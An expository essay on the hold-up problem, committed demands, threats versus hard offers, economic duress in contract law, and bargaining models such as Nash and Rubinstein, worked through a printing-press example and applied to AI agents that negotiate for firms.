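# The hold-up problem and the protection of AI agents against committed demands

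## How hold-up works and what it shares with a committed demand

In the economics of contracts, the hold-up problem begins when one party to a deal makes an investment that is worth much less outside that deal. The other party can then demand better terms. Che and Sákovics, in *The Hold-up Problem*, define hold-up as arising when a trading partner can take part of the return on such an investment once it has been made. Investors who foresee this tend to invest too little or not at all. Economists have used the problem to explain why firms sign long contracts and make things they could buy. It also matters for AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf, because an agent that weighs only the consequences of its present choice will give in to a demand it can no longer change.

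### A printing press with one good customer

The standard illustration comes from Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The owner of a printing press installs it for a newspaper publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price, spread over its life, adds $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher could use it where it stands, but would pay at most $3,500 a day.

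Once the press is in place, the $4,000 no longer affects the owner's decisions, because the owner bears that cost whether the press runs or not. They now depend on how much more the press earns here than it would elsewhere. Here it brings in $5,500 less $1,500 in running costs, and elsewhere it would fetch $1,000, so the difference is $3,000 a day. Economists call this difference a quasi-rent. The owner in the example collects it but makes no profit, because the $5,500 only covers the running costs and the $4,000.

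The publisher cannot capture the whole $3,000, because the owner would switch to the second publisher if the price fell below $3,500. The publisher can capture at most $5,500 less $3,500, or $2,000 a day. This amount is the appropriable quasi-rent, the difference between what an installed asset earns from its present user and what the next-best user would pay. Without the second publisher, the full $3,000 would be at risk, and the publisher could push the price down to almost $2,500.

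This can happen without a monopoly in the usual sense. Even if any number of firms were free to supply a press, there would be a quasi-rent because the machine is costly to move once it is installed. Klein and colleagues also point out the reverse case, in which an asset that its owner can move at no cost, in a market closed to newcomers, earns a monopoly rent but no quasi-rent.

If the publisher now announces that it will pay no more than $4,000 a day, perhaps claiming that the newspaper business is depressed, the owner has three options left.

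| The owner's choice | Left each day after running costs |
|---|---|
| Accept $4,000 from the publisher | $2,500 |
| Rent to the second publisher at $3,500 | $2,000 |
| Move the press elsewhere | $1,000 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is less than the $4,000 a day that the press cost to buy. By accepting, the owner loses $1,500 a day on the venture as a whole. The owner accepts anyway, because the next best of the three options is $500 a day worse.

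The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A daily newspaper cannot wait a week for a replacement press, so the owner might allege breakdowns or heavy maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Even an illegal threat to remove the press can work, because the publisher would suffer badly before a court could act. Klein and colleagues connect this risk to the fact that newspaper publishers at the time generally owned their presses, while book publishers generally did not. A book publisher plans further ahead and can send the work to a press anywhere in the country, so no press becomes tied to one book publisher.

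### Why an investor who foresees the demand stays away

An owner who has not yet bought the press can work out what will happen by backward induction, which means finding the best choice at the last move and using it to settle the move before. The last move is the owner's reply to the publisher's offer. With the press installed, the owner will accept anything above $3,500. Knowing this, the publisher offers slightly more than $3,500. After running costs, that leaves about $2,000 a day, which doesn't cover the fixed cost of $4,000, so the owner does not buy.

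The money transferred in a hold-up and the investment that never happens are different kinds of loss. Suppose a day's printing is worth $6,500 to the publisher, a figure added here because the example doesn't specify one. Supplying it costs $5,500 in full, so the press produces a joint gain of $1,000 a day. If the owner installs the press and the publisher then forces the price down from $5,500 to $3,500, $2,000 a day moves from the owner to the publisher, and the joint gain is still $1,000. If the owner foresees the demand and never installs the press, the joint gain disappears and the publisher loses too. The publisher would gladly have paid $5,500, but before the press is installed it cannot convince the owner that it will keep paying that price.

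Firms that fear hold-up can take many costly half-measures between investing fully and not investing at all. Klein and colleagues expect them to buy less specialised equipment to avoid being locked in, to keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having, and to hold larger stocks. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, the economist Oliver Williamson (2009) similarly expects that when the parties cannot make credible commitments, general-purpose investments will replace specialised ones and some deals will never happen.

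This makes hold-up hard to observe. If everyone foresees the demand, nobody gets the chance to make it, and the only trace is that nobody bought the press. Brooks (2016), in *The holdup game*, remarks that the problem is well defined in theory, where economists generally use "hold-up" to mean the underinvestment itself, but that actual hold-up behaviour "remains elusive". The most-cited case, between General Motors and its supplier Fisher Body, is still in dispute.

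The pessimistic prediction also depends on the order of play. In the calculation above, the owner invests once, and the publisher then names a price that the owner can only accept or reject. Other bargaining rules leave the investor with more. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, Che and Sákovics (2004) modeled parties who can keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that sufficiently patient parties need not underinvest.

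### How two parties come to depend on each other

Williamson used the term asset specificity for how much value an asset loses when it goes to another use or another user. The accounting distinction between fixed and variable costs does not capture this. A general-purpose building is a fixed cost, but its owner can rent it to someone else. Training staff in procedures that only one firm uses counts as a variable cost, but most of that money is lost if the firm closes.

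Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, distinguishes four forms of asset specificity. Site specificity comes from location, as with a refinery at the end of the only pipeline. Physical specificity comes from design, as with a die that stamps body panels for one model of Ford and is of little use to any other carmaker. Dedicated assets are capacity that a supplier adds for one customer. Human specificity comes from what people know, and Williamson quotes Alfred Marshall's example of a head clerk whose knowledge of the business has no value outside it. If the clerk left, the firm might lose several times the clerk's salary, and the clerk could probably not earn half that salary elsewhere. Tadelis and Williamson (2012), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, note that such a tie can develop without planning as people learn to work together.

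Specific assets reduce competition. Before the publisher signs with anyone, many press owners may compete for the work, which limits what any of them can charge. After one of them has installed a press, the others can no longer compete on equal terms, and the publisher and that owner are left to bargain with each other. Williamson called this shift from many possible partners to one the "fundamental transformation". A long relationship alone does not cause it. A supplier of standard screws may keep the same customer for twenty years, but only by continually matching rival bids, and either side can leave at any time without much loss.

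Hold-up can happen even under a contract, because real contracts are incomplete. Foreseeing every contingency is impossible or prohibitively expensive, circumstances change, and courts are too slow and know too little to fill the gaps well. Tadelis and Williamson accept that specificity alone would do no harm if the parties could write down in advance what each must do and pay in every eventuality. The publisher in the example did sign at $5,500, but it could still look for an excuse to reopen the price, and an owner who sued would have to endure the delay.

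The last condition for hold-up is a willingness to exploit the gap. Williamson called this opportunism, "self-interest seeking with guile", which includes lying and cheating but more often involves subtler deceit. Without it, the two sides would need only one clause, promising to disclose what they know, maximise their joint profit, and split the gains in a ratio fixed at the start. He placed obedience at the opposite extreme and noted that robots obey without social conditioning, though within a limited range of responses. But an AI agent can press every advantage against another firm precisely because it obeys the firm that deploys it. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents with no contract to protect them never invested, whereas 41.5 per cent of human pairs had.

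The idea developed over about forty years. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate production so well, and answered that using a market has costs. In 1971 Williamson traced an important part of those costs to specific assets. Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, described a firm that can choose among suppliers until it has built its plant, after which its chosen supplier can "hold up" the firm. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup*, thinks this may be the term's first use in the economics of contracts, though lawyers already used it. The 1978 article with the printing press became the standard reference.

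### The committed demand

The press owner gave in because the demand had already been made and nothing the owner did could change that. Causal decision theory, a general theory of choice in philosophy, works in the same way. An agent following it chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences, taking what is already settled as fixed. The anonymous overview *Causal decision theories* describes doing this by picturing the world as it is at the moment of acting, changing only the act, and following the consequences forward.

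The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out a version by David Lewis that makes the rule exact. List the possible ways K₁, K₂ and so on in which the things the agent cares about might depend on its present acts. The agent does not know which of them holds, but its choice has no influence on the matter. The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = P(K₁) · U(K₁ and A) + P(K₂) · U(K₂ and A) + …

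where P is a probability and U the value of the outcome. The probabilities are the same for every act, because no act can alter them.

Either the publisher really has bound itself to pay no more than $4,000, or it is bluffing and will go back to $5,500 if the press owner refuses. Let p be the probability that it is bound. Accepting leaves the owner $2,500 a day in either case. Refusing leaves $2,000 if the publisher is bound, since the owner must then turn to the second publisher, and $4,000 if it is bluffing, for an average of $4,000 − $2,000p. Accepting is better whenever p is above three quarters, so the publisher gains by convincing the owner that it is bound. Klein and colleagues wrote that the owner would be stuck if the publisher could "effectively announce" its limit, and an announcement is effective only if the owner believes it.

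A demand is committed when its maker has bound itself, before the other side chooses, not to settle for less. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1956 how a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to retreat. The simplest setting is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and a responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, considers a responder that follows causal decision theory. If offered $1, it accepts because $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer that knows this offers $1.

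Whoever commits first has the advantage, whether proposer or responder. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) show this with a game in which the two divide €12, and the proposer receives €2 and the responder nothing if they fail to agree. Without commitment, backward induction gives the proposer all €12. If the responder can announce a binding minimum beforehand, the responder demands €10, leaving the proposer with the same €2 it would receive without an agreement. In the laboratory, however, participants mostly committed to something near an equal split.

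Hold-up and the committed demand thus share a two-part mechanism. Once the other side's position is fixed, conceding is the best reply. Because the other side can foresee the concession, the demand is worth making. If the publisher expected a refusal, it would only lose the press by announcing a limit of $4,000. The second part may be more dangerous for an AI agent, since a counterparty might foresee the agent's concession with unusual confidence. Yudkowsky assumes that players know each other's algorithms and predict each other by simulation or proof.

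For a causal decision theorist, the effect of refusing today on future demands is one of the consequences of refusing, and it may justify a refusal. The theorist can also favor preparing in advance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains in discussing Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already rewarded those it expected to pass up a sure gain. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to pass up the gain ahead of time, and still hold that passing it up is irrational when the moment comes. Similarly, a known habit of refusing would have been worth having for the press owner before the publisher bound itself, but refusing afterwards costs $500 a day.

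Unlike hold-up, a committed demand doesn't require an earlier investment. An investor can avoid hold-up by not investing, though it then gives up the gains from the investment. In Yudkowsky's example of a committed demand, the only used car for sale in a town is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the owner must either accept $300 of the $3,000 gain from the sale or lose the sale. The buyer threatens only to walk away, so this demand differs from a threat to do harm. But the owner can't avoid the demand by withholding an investment, because the owner never made one.

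## Threats, hard offers and the baseline that separates them

The car buyer who will pay no more than $5,300 and a robber who demands a wallet can both be committed to their demands, and an agent that weighs only what it can still change gives in to both. Most people would still call only the robber's demand a threat. The buyer makes a hard offer, which is a demand for most of the gains from a deal, backed only by refusal to deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that threats and offers share one form, in which one party will do something if and only if the other does something else. The wording of a demand therefore doesn't settle which it is, since "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

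### What the demander would do anyway

One test is whether the party making the demand would lose by doing what it announces. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, notes that a firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may only be describing its own incentives. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that doesn't give way has no reason to ram anyone, before or after the other car moves, and gains only if the other driver believes the threat and yields.

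The two kinds of demand also need different commitments. A buyer making a hard offer only has to commit to a price, but a threat has to be conditional. If the press owner removed the press whatever the publisher did, the owner would just lose the income, so the owner must commit to removing it only if the publisher refuses to pay more. The owner may also have to promise not to make another demand later, since otherwise the publisher has less reason to pay. Schelling treats a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain and observes that it can be hard to make. For example, a kidnapper may want to free a prisoner who is willing to stay silent, but neither can find a way to make that silence binding.

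If a day's printing is worth $6,500 to the publisher, as assumed earlier, it gains $1,000 a day at the agreed price of $5,500. With no other printer available, it would lose that $1,000 by walking away, so under the cost test its announcement that it will not pay more than $4,000 resembles the driver's threat. If another printer would do the work for $4,000, walking away would save it $1,500 a day, and the same announcement would be plain information. The test depends on the demander's alternatives and does not settle whether the target is harmed.

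Commitment complicates the test, because a publisher that has staked its reputation on a limit may now lose more by backing down than by walking away. The test therefore applies to the incentives the publisher had before it committed itself. The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge similarly distinguishes contrived threats from uncontrived warnings. A warning is uncontrived if the announced action would have happened even if threats had been impossible.

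### Worse off than what?

The other approach defines a threat by its effect on the target. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick set out conditions for coercion that still shape discussion of the subject. Roughly, A coerces B if A credibly announces a consequence that makes some act less attractive to B, intending to prevent the act, and B refrains partly to avoid the consequence. The announcement is a threat if the consequence would leave B worse off than a baseline, which Nozick called the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber makes a threat because the victim would normally keep both money and life. A customer who turns down a holiday package would have gone without the holiday anyway, so the travel agent has only made an offer.

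"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, which Kiener's *Coercion* calls the statistical and the moral baseline. The two can classify the same proposal differently. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, since the slave is usually beaten, but a threat by the moral baseline, since the slave ought never to be beaten.

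*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which the baselines give the opposite results. A drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. This is a threat compared with the usual sale, but an offer compared with what the supplier morally should do, which is sell no drugs at all. Nozick judged it a threat, and his rule was to use whichever baseline the target prefers. That works for both cases, but it is odd for the target's preferences to decide what counts as a threat. If they decided every case, as the philosopher Michael Gorr proposed, a power company that cut off customers for not paying would be coercing them, because everyone would prefer free electricity.

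Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard treatment, used the moral baseline. He held that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than the target ought to be, which often means the proposer would violate a right. To be coercive, the proposal must also leave the target no reasonable choice but to give in. The teaching handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) gives the example of a man who offers to save a drowning swimmer for $10,000. The swimmer would otherwise drown, so the proposal is an offer by the statistical baseline, but it is a threat by the moral baseline if the man has a duty to attempt the rescue.

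Zimmerman objects that a moral baseline makes the question of coercion depend on a prior judgment about justice. People who dispute whether low wages are coercive think they are arguing about freedom, but with a moral baseline they would first have to agree on whether the wages are just, and that agreement would settle the dispute. Zimmerman prefers to ask what the target could have had without the proposer's interference. If an employer offers a pittance to someone stranded on an island, the offer is coercive if the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats. An employer who merely found the person there may be exploiting them but is not coercing them.

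### The printing press at $3,600

Suppose the press is installed and the publisher will now pay no more than $3,600 a day. After running costs, the owner would keep $2,100.

| Baseline | Owner's money each day | Effect of accepting $3,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent to the second publisher at $3,500 | $2,000 | $100 better |
| The publisher keeps paying $5,500 | $4,000 | $1,900 worse |
| The owner never bought the press | $4,000, not spent on a press | $1,900 worse |

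The last two rows agree because the owner only breaks even at $5,500. The demand is therefore an offer compared with serving the owner's next-best customer, but a harm compared with never having met the publisher.

While the contract runs, the publisher owes $5,500, so by the moral baseline its proposal to pay only $3,600 is a threat to break its word. Once the contract has expired, the publisher owes nothing and the same proposal is a hard offer, although the owner's loss is no smaller. If the publisher is known to demand a lower price from every supplier once the equipment is in place, the statistical baseline also makes the proposal an offer, because a low price is then the normal course of events. Zimmerman's test is hard to apply because the publisher does not stop the owner from leaving, but without its promise of $5,500 the owner would have no press at risk.

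An owner who foresees the demand will not buy the press, whether the demand is a threat or a hard offer. The distinction matters for deciding who should get help and what kind of help would work.

### Where contract law draws the line

In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), men who had signed on for a salmon season in Alaska stopped work after they arrived and demanded higher wages. The company could not replace them there, so its superintendent agreed. The company later refused to pay the increase, and the court took its side. The new promise lacked consideration, meaning something given in return, because the men had promised only the work they already owed.

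Modern American courts are more likely to ask whether there was economic duress. *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2003) explains that courts usually examine the victim's position. A party can escape a concession if an improper threat left it "no reasonable alternative". In *Austin v. Loral*, a 1971 New York case, the buyer had to show that it could not get the goods elsewhere and that suing for breach would not have made up the loss. A separate rule upholds contract changes that are fair given circumstances nobody anticipated.

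Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that courts should look at the threatening party instead, and enforce any concession made to a credible threat. Suppose a supplier has agreed to deliver a part for $100 and its cost then rises to $130. The buyer values the part at $180. Lawsuits are slow and uncertain, so breaking the contract would cost the supplier only $10 and bring the buyer only $10. The supplier's threat to break it is credible if

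C − p > D

where C is the cost of delivering, p the agreed price and D what the supplier expects to lose by breaking the contract. Here $30 exceeds $10, so the supplier will not deliver unless the price rises to at least $120. At $140 the buyer still gains $40, four times what it would get by suing. But if the supplier expects a court to cancel the increase afterwards, it won't bother to ask for one, and the buyer is left with $10.

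On this argument the duress test is also redundant. A buyer with a good alternative would have refused the increase, so only buyers without one concede, and courts applying the test would cancel all their concessions. In *Kelsey-Hayes v. Galtaco* (1990), a loss-making supplier of brake parts obtained a price rise of 30 per cent and another a month later. The court considered how badly a stoppage would have hurt the buyer, but not whether the supplier would have closed without the increases, as Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think it would have.

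Their rule would still protect the press owner from ordinary hold-up. A publisher that gains $1,000 a day at $5,500 and has no other printer would not leave, so a court should cancel any reduction it extracts. If the newspaper trade has collapsed and a day's printing is now worth only $5,000, the publisher loses $500 a day under the contract and will leave if damages would cost it less. An enforceable price of $4,800 would then leave the owner $3,300 after running costs, which is better than $2,000 from the second publisher and a doubtful lawsuit. A court would have to check whether the publisher's claim of hard times is true.

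The press owner's threat to pull out the press is harder to judge. Klein and colleagues call it credible because of the publisher's losses. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that the victim's loss does not by itself make a threat credible, because credibility depends on whether the owner would prefer to carry it out. They accept that the threat might still be credible if the owner withholds the press one day at a time, since each day adds only a little legal liability while the publisher's losses mount.

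The main difficulty with Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's proposal is that a party can deliberately make its threats credible. They concede that a supplier might inflate its own costs, or take on so much debt that it could never pay damages, and that this weakens their case. They suggest that courts refuse to enforce concessions obtained this way when the courts can detect the tactic. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, would cancel any concession that rests on an investment made solely to transfer wealth. Elhauge goes further by rejecting credibility as the dividing line, since a contrived threat can be credible and still coerce.

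The argument also assumes that the threat already exists. In *Credible Coercion* (2004), Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that cancelling concessions can help the victim even against a credible threat if it deters people from making such threats. Whether it deters them depends on what they would have done with no prospect of a concession they could keep. The supplier facing a cost of $130 would have stopped delivering anyway, while someone who spent money only to gain the power to do harm might not have spent it.

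### How far the analogy reaches for AI agents

A hold-up victim becomes exposed by investing, but someone can threaten an agent that has invested nothing. For example, a person who finds a flaw in a company's software might threaten to exploit it unless the company's AI agent pays, and the company would have been better off if that person had never existed.

Several remedies for hold-up therefore do little against threats. A long-term contract requires a relationship that predates the demand. A bond requires a counterparty willing to put money at risk in advance, and a stranger planning a threat has no reason to do that. A second publisher willing to pay $5,000 instead of $3,500 would greatly improve the press owner's position, but another customer would not help the company with the flawed software. Cancelling the concession afterwards could help in both situations if a court can identify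 the counterparty and recover what the agent gave up.

How much the demander would lose by carrying out the demand matters just as much. A demander that refuses to trade may lose the whole gain from the deal, or nothing if it has an equally good partner. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, through effort, destroyed value or the risk of punishment. A threatener that expects a refusal then has little reason to make the threat, and policies of refusing threats depend on this. An agent that applies the same policy to a buyer with another seller waiting only loses the sale, and one that applies it to the supplier whose costs really have risen brings about the breach. An agent that refuses threats but accepts hard offers and heeds warnings has to tell the three apart, often without knowing what the other side stands to lose.

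Some defences work without anyone having to judge whether a demand is a threat or a hard offer. Schelling notes that a kidnapper who cannot reach the family cannot expect a ransom, and that trade negotiators who may discuss only cheese and cars are hard to pressure with a punitive tariff on something else. A company could limit its AI agent to discussing price and delivery, so that the agent has no power to give in to a threat about anything else. The other side must know about the restriction before it commits itself. The restriction does little against hold-up, because the demand is then about price, which the agent is allowed to discuss.

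On one view, two AI systems trying to settle a conflict must choose an outcome and then enforce it. Enforcement looks manageable, since the systems might inspect each other's code or jointly build a successor to carry out the agreement. Choosing a fair outcome is harder, and the hardest part, on this view, is distinguishing bargaining from extortion.

Suppose two agents can create 10 units of value together, each gets nothing without a deal, and they split the gain equally, 5 each. One agent then commits to destroying 4 units of the other's property if talks fail, and would lose 1 unit itself by doing so. Failure would leave the threatener at −1 and the other agent at −4, so an agreement now gains them 15 in total. Splitting that gain equally leaves the threatener with 6.5 and the other agent with 3.5. The threat creates no value, but it moves 1.5 units to the threatener by changing the baseline.

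A rule of ignoring threats would restore the equal split, but only if the 4 units counted as a threatened harm and not as a benefit that the other agent was free to withdraw. For the printing press, that depended on whether the contract was still in force. Two AI agents that meet without a contract, a shared legal system or an established custom have much less basis for deciding which it is.

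## How bargaining rules and the power to commit set the loss

To decide how much to invest, an agent needs to know its bargaining share, θ, which is the fraction of the value created by the investment that it will keep after bargaining. It does not need to know whether the demand it expects will be a threat or a hard offer. The press owner had to buy a whole press or none, so a low share stopped the investment altogether. An investor that can adjust the amount gradually invests less as its share falls.

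### What a smaller share costs

Suppose an investor who spends i creates a value v(i) that exists only within the relationship. The investor pays the whole cost but keeps only θ of the value, and so chooses i to make θv(i) − i as large as possible. The best choice is the point where the last dollar spent brings the investor exactly one dollar back:

θv′(i) = 1

where v′(i) is the value that one more dollar of investment adds. The two parties together would do best at v′(i) = 1. If each further dollar adds less than the one before, an investor with a share below 1 stops too early. With a half share, the investor stops when another dollar would still add two dollars of value.

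For example, if v(i) = 20√i, then v′(i) = 10/√i and the investor spends i = 100θ². This creates value of 200θ, so the joint surplus (value less cost) is 200θ − 100θ². The surplus peaks at 100 when θ = 1, so the loss from a smaller share is 100(1 − θ)².

| Investor's share θ | Investment | Value created | Investor's profit | Partner's gain | Joint surplus | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
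| ¼ | 6.25 | 50 | 6.25 | 37.50 | 43.75 | 56.25 |
| ½ | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| ¾ | 56.25 | 150 | 56.25 | 37.50 | 93.75 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the investor loses a tenth of the value to the partner, their joint profit falls by only 1, but if the investor loses half, it falls by 25. Splitting the value equally (θ = ½) also gives the partner twice as much profit as the investor, because only the investor paid for the investment.

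The partner does best when the investor keeps half. But like the publisher, it cannot convince the investor beforehand that it will take no more than half.

### Who makes the last offer

The rules of bargaining determine θ. If the partner makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer after the investment, θ is zero, as it is for the responder in the ultimatum game. If the investor makes that offer, θ is 1. If a random draw decides who makes it, θ is somewhere in between. *Investing in a Relationship* (Halac 2015) gives one party this right with probability λ, and notes that when both sides know all the facts, the expected result is the same as dividing the gains in the proportions λ and 1 − λ.

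Other models reach an equal split without a coin toss. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash left the offers out and asked which division would satisfy a few reasonable conditions, such as wasting none of the gains and treating identical parties alike. The answer is the division that maximises

(a − a₀)(b − b₀)

where a and b are what the two parties receive, and a₀ and b₀ what they would have without a deal. If both care only about money, each gets its no-deal payoff plus half of the gain.

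In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled bargaining as a sequence of offers. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each round of delay shrinks its value to a fraction δ of what it was. Let x be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now, so the current proposer must offer δx and keeps the rest. Hence x = 1 − δx, or x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 per cent and the responder accepts at once. If the parties differ in patience, the more patient one gets more. A proposer with a δ of 0.9 facing a responder with a δ of 0.8 gets about 71 per cent.

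Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, describes the Nash and Rubinstein models as two different justifications for an equal split. Rubinstein's result approaches Nash's as the time between offers shrinks, if both parties are equally patient. In both models, the investor receives no compensation for money already spent.

The models can differ on what an outside option is worth. Assume again that a day's printing is worth $6,500 to the publisher and costs $1,500 to run, so once the press is installed the two sides have $5,000 a day to divide. If they bargain as equals and the owner has no other customer, each gets $2,500, at a price of $4,000. Suppose a second publisher then offers the owner $3,500, which would leave the owner $2,000 after running costs. With alternating offers this changes nothing, because the owner is already getting more. An outside option matters only when it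 binds, meaning that it beats what the party would get by staying. If the second publisher offered $5,000, the first would have to match that price but would not have to go higher. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

But if the owner can print for the second publisher during the dispute, the $2,000 is income that the owner receives without an agreement, so it belongs in Nash's formula as the no-deal payoff. The owner then gets $2,000 plus half of the remaining $3,000, which makes $3,500 a day, and the price is $5,000. That still doesn't cover the press, which costs $4,000 a day.

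A party may also exaggerate its outside option. *Investments as Signals of Outside Options* (Goldlücke, 2011) models a seller who privately knows how much of the value it could realise alone, and a buyer who makes the only offer. The seller invests more to look as though it has a good alternative. This reduces the underinvestment, but some deals fail because the buyer mistakes a real alternative for a bluff and offers too little.

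Spreading the investment over time can also help. In *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, Pitchford and Snyder (2004) take a case in which hold-up stops all investment and show that some becomes possible if the seller can invest in gradual steps. A buyer who seizes the return on an early step risks losing the later investment.

The simplest solution is to let the investor set the price. The investor then keeps the full return on every dollar and invests efficiently. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed that, when both sides can see the investment and bargain efficiently, an investor with less than full bargaining power invests too little.

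But this solution fails when both sides have to invest. Suppose each party makes its own investment with the returns in the table, and one keeps a share θ of all the value while the other keeps 1 − θ. The combined loss is 100(1 − θ)² + 100θ². If one side has all the bargaining power, the loss is 100 of a possible 200, and with an equal split it is 50. No value of θ brings the loss to zero, because raising one investor's share lowers the other's.

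Private information can also distort what people invest in. In *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information and the Hold-up Problem*, Skrzypacz (2004) finds that parties may choose investments that make it harder for each side to know the other's position, even when this reduces the total surplus.

### When the other side cannot see the investment

A partner that cannot see what the investor has done must guess how much it can demand. Whether this protects the investor depends on how many offers the partner can make.

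Suppose a part is worth 10 to a manufacturer, or 20 if the manufacturer first spends 4 on improving its product. The supplier has no costs and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the supplier can see the part's value to the manufacturer, it charges that full value, so the manufacturer does not invest. The joint surplus is then 10 instead of 16.

If the supplier cannot see the value, both sides randomize in equilibrium. If the manufacturer were sure the supplier would ask for 10, it would invest, and the supplier would then do better by asking for 20. But the manufacturer would not invest if it were sure the supplier would ask for 20, and the supplier would then do better by asking for 10. In equilibrium the manufacturer invests half the time, which makes the supplier indifferent between a sure 10 and an even chance of 20. The supplier asks for 20 three times in five, so the investment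 returns 4 on average, which equals its cost. The manufacturer makes no profit, the supplier averages 10, and the joint surplus is still 10. The value added by the investment is offset by its cost and by the sales lost when the supplier asks for 20 and the manufacturer has not invested.

*The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024), from which this example is adapted, shows that the result depends on how costs rise. Suppose the manufacturer's cost of reaching the higher value with probability f, which it chooses, rises from 4f to 4f + 6f². If the supplier asks for 10, the manufacturer stops at f = ½, because raising f further would cost more than it brings in. The supplier is then willing to ask for 10 every time. The manufacturer makes 1.5 and the joint surplus is 11.5, the most that these costs allow. The higher cost leaves the pair better off because it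 keeps the manufacturer from investing so often that the supplier would profit from asking a high price.

Repeated offers change the outcome more radically. *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (Gul 2001) shows that when the seller makes all the offers but can make them in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently even though it has no bargaining power. After a refusal, the seller has a strong incentive to lower the price immediately, and the buyer knows this. The seller still gets the whole surplus. With the figures above, the manufacturer would almost always invest, and the average price would be about 16, which would let the manufacturer recover the 4 it invested but make no profit.

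Secrecy helps only with investments that benefit the investor directly, such as a seller lowering its own costs. If a seller improves the product for the buyer, a buyer who can't see the improvement won't pay for it. Halac finds that secrecy has a similar drawback in long relationships. A firm whose workers can't see how well its investment has paid off keeps more of the return, but the workers have less reason to believe that the firm values the relationship enough to honour its promises of bonuses. Where those promises are informal and the firm has most of the bargaining power, the total surplus is larger when workers can see the return.

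An AI agent might lose the protection of secrecy if its counterparty could read its records or predict its choices from its code.

### When both sides try to bind themselves

Gul's result depends on the seller being unable to keep itself from cutting the price. If it could commit to one price, the game would reduce to a single offer and the waste would return. Both sides may therefore want to use commitment as a bargaining move.

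Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 by paying more than that. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would now lose $2,000 instead of gaining $3,000, and so would rather walk away. A seller who can see the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The seller can undermine the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. A contract is a strong commitment only if it is hard to renegotiate. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that negotiating with all of them would cost too much.

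A bargainer can also commit to a demand by negotiating through an agent with fixed instructions. If a company's directors authorise its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. Union leaders can commit in a similar way by persuading members that the employer can afford $2 an hour, because the leaders might then lose their positions if they settled for $1.60. A price limit that an AI agent cannot change would work the same way if the other side could verify it.

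If both sides can commit to a demand, their commitments may be incompatible. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who negotiate by letter. An offer binds its writer once signed, but the other side doesn't know about it until the letter arrives. Each may sign before hearing from the other, and if their prices are incompatible, there is no sale. A party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment can't reach it in time to deter it.

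Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned the idea into a formal model. Two parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each party privately learns how large a penalty it would bear for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, the deal is lost. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, notes that, surprisingly, some risk of disagreement is unavoidable in this model when large penalties are unlikely. A plausible reason is that each side then expects the other to back down, so an aggressive demand seems safe.

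If both sides know the costs of backing down beforehand, they still reach a deal, and the costs affect only how they divide the gains. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analyses this case for costs that rise with the size of the concession. Suppose two parties are dividing $100 and each loses a further dollar for every dollar it gives up from its demand. If one demands $90, the other can demand $50. Giving way would then bring the second party $10 at a cost of $40, so it holds firm. The first party would get $50 at the same cost, so it gives way. An extreme demand gives the opponent the stronger commitment because it leaves the opponent too little to gain by giving way.

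For this reason, neither party can expect more than about $67 or less than about $33 in Dutta's model. If backing down becomes three times as costly for one party, that party's share is between $60 and $80.
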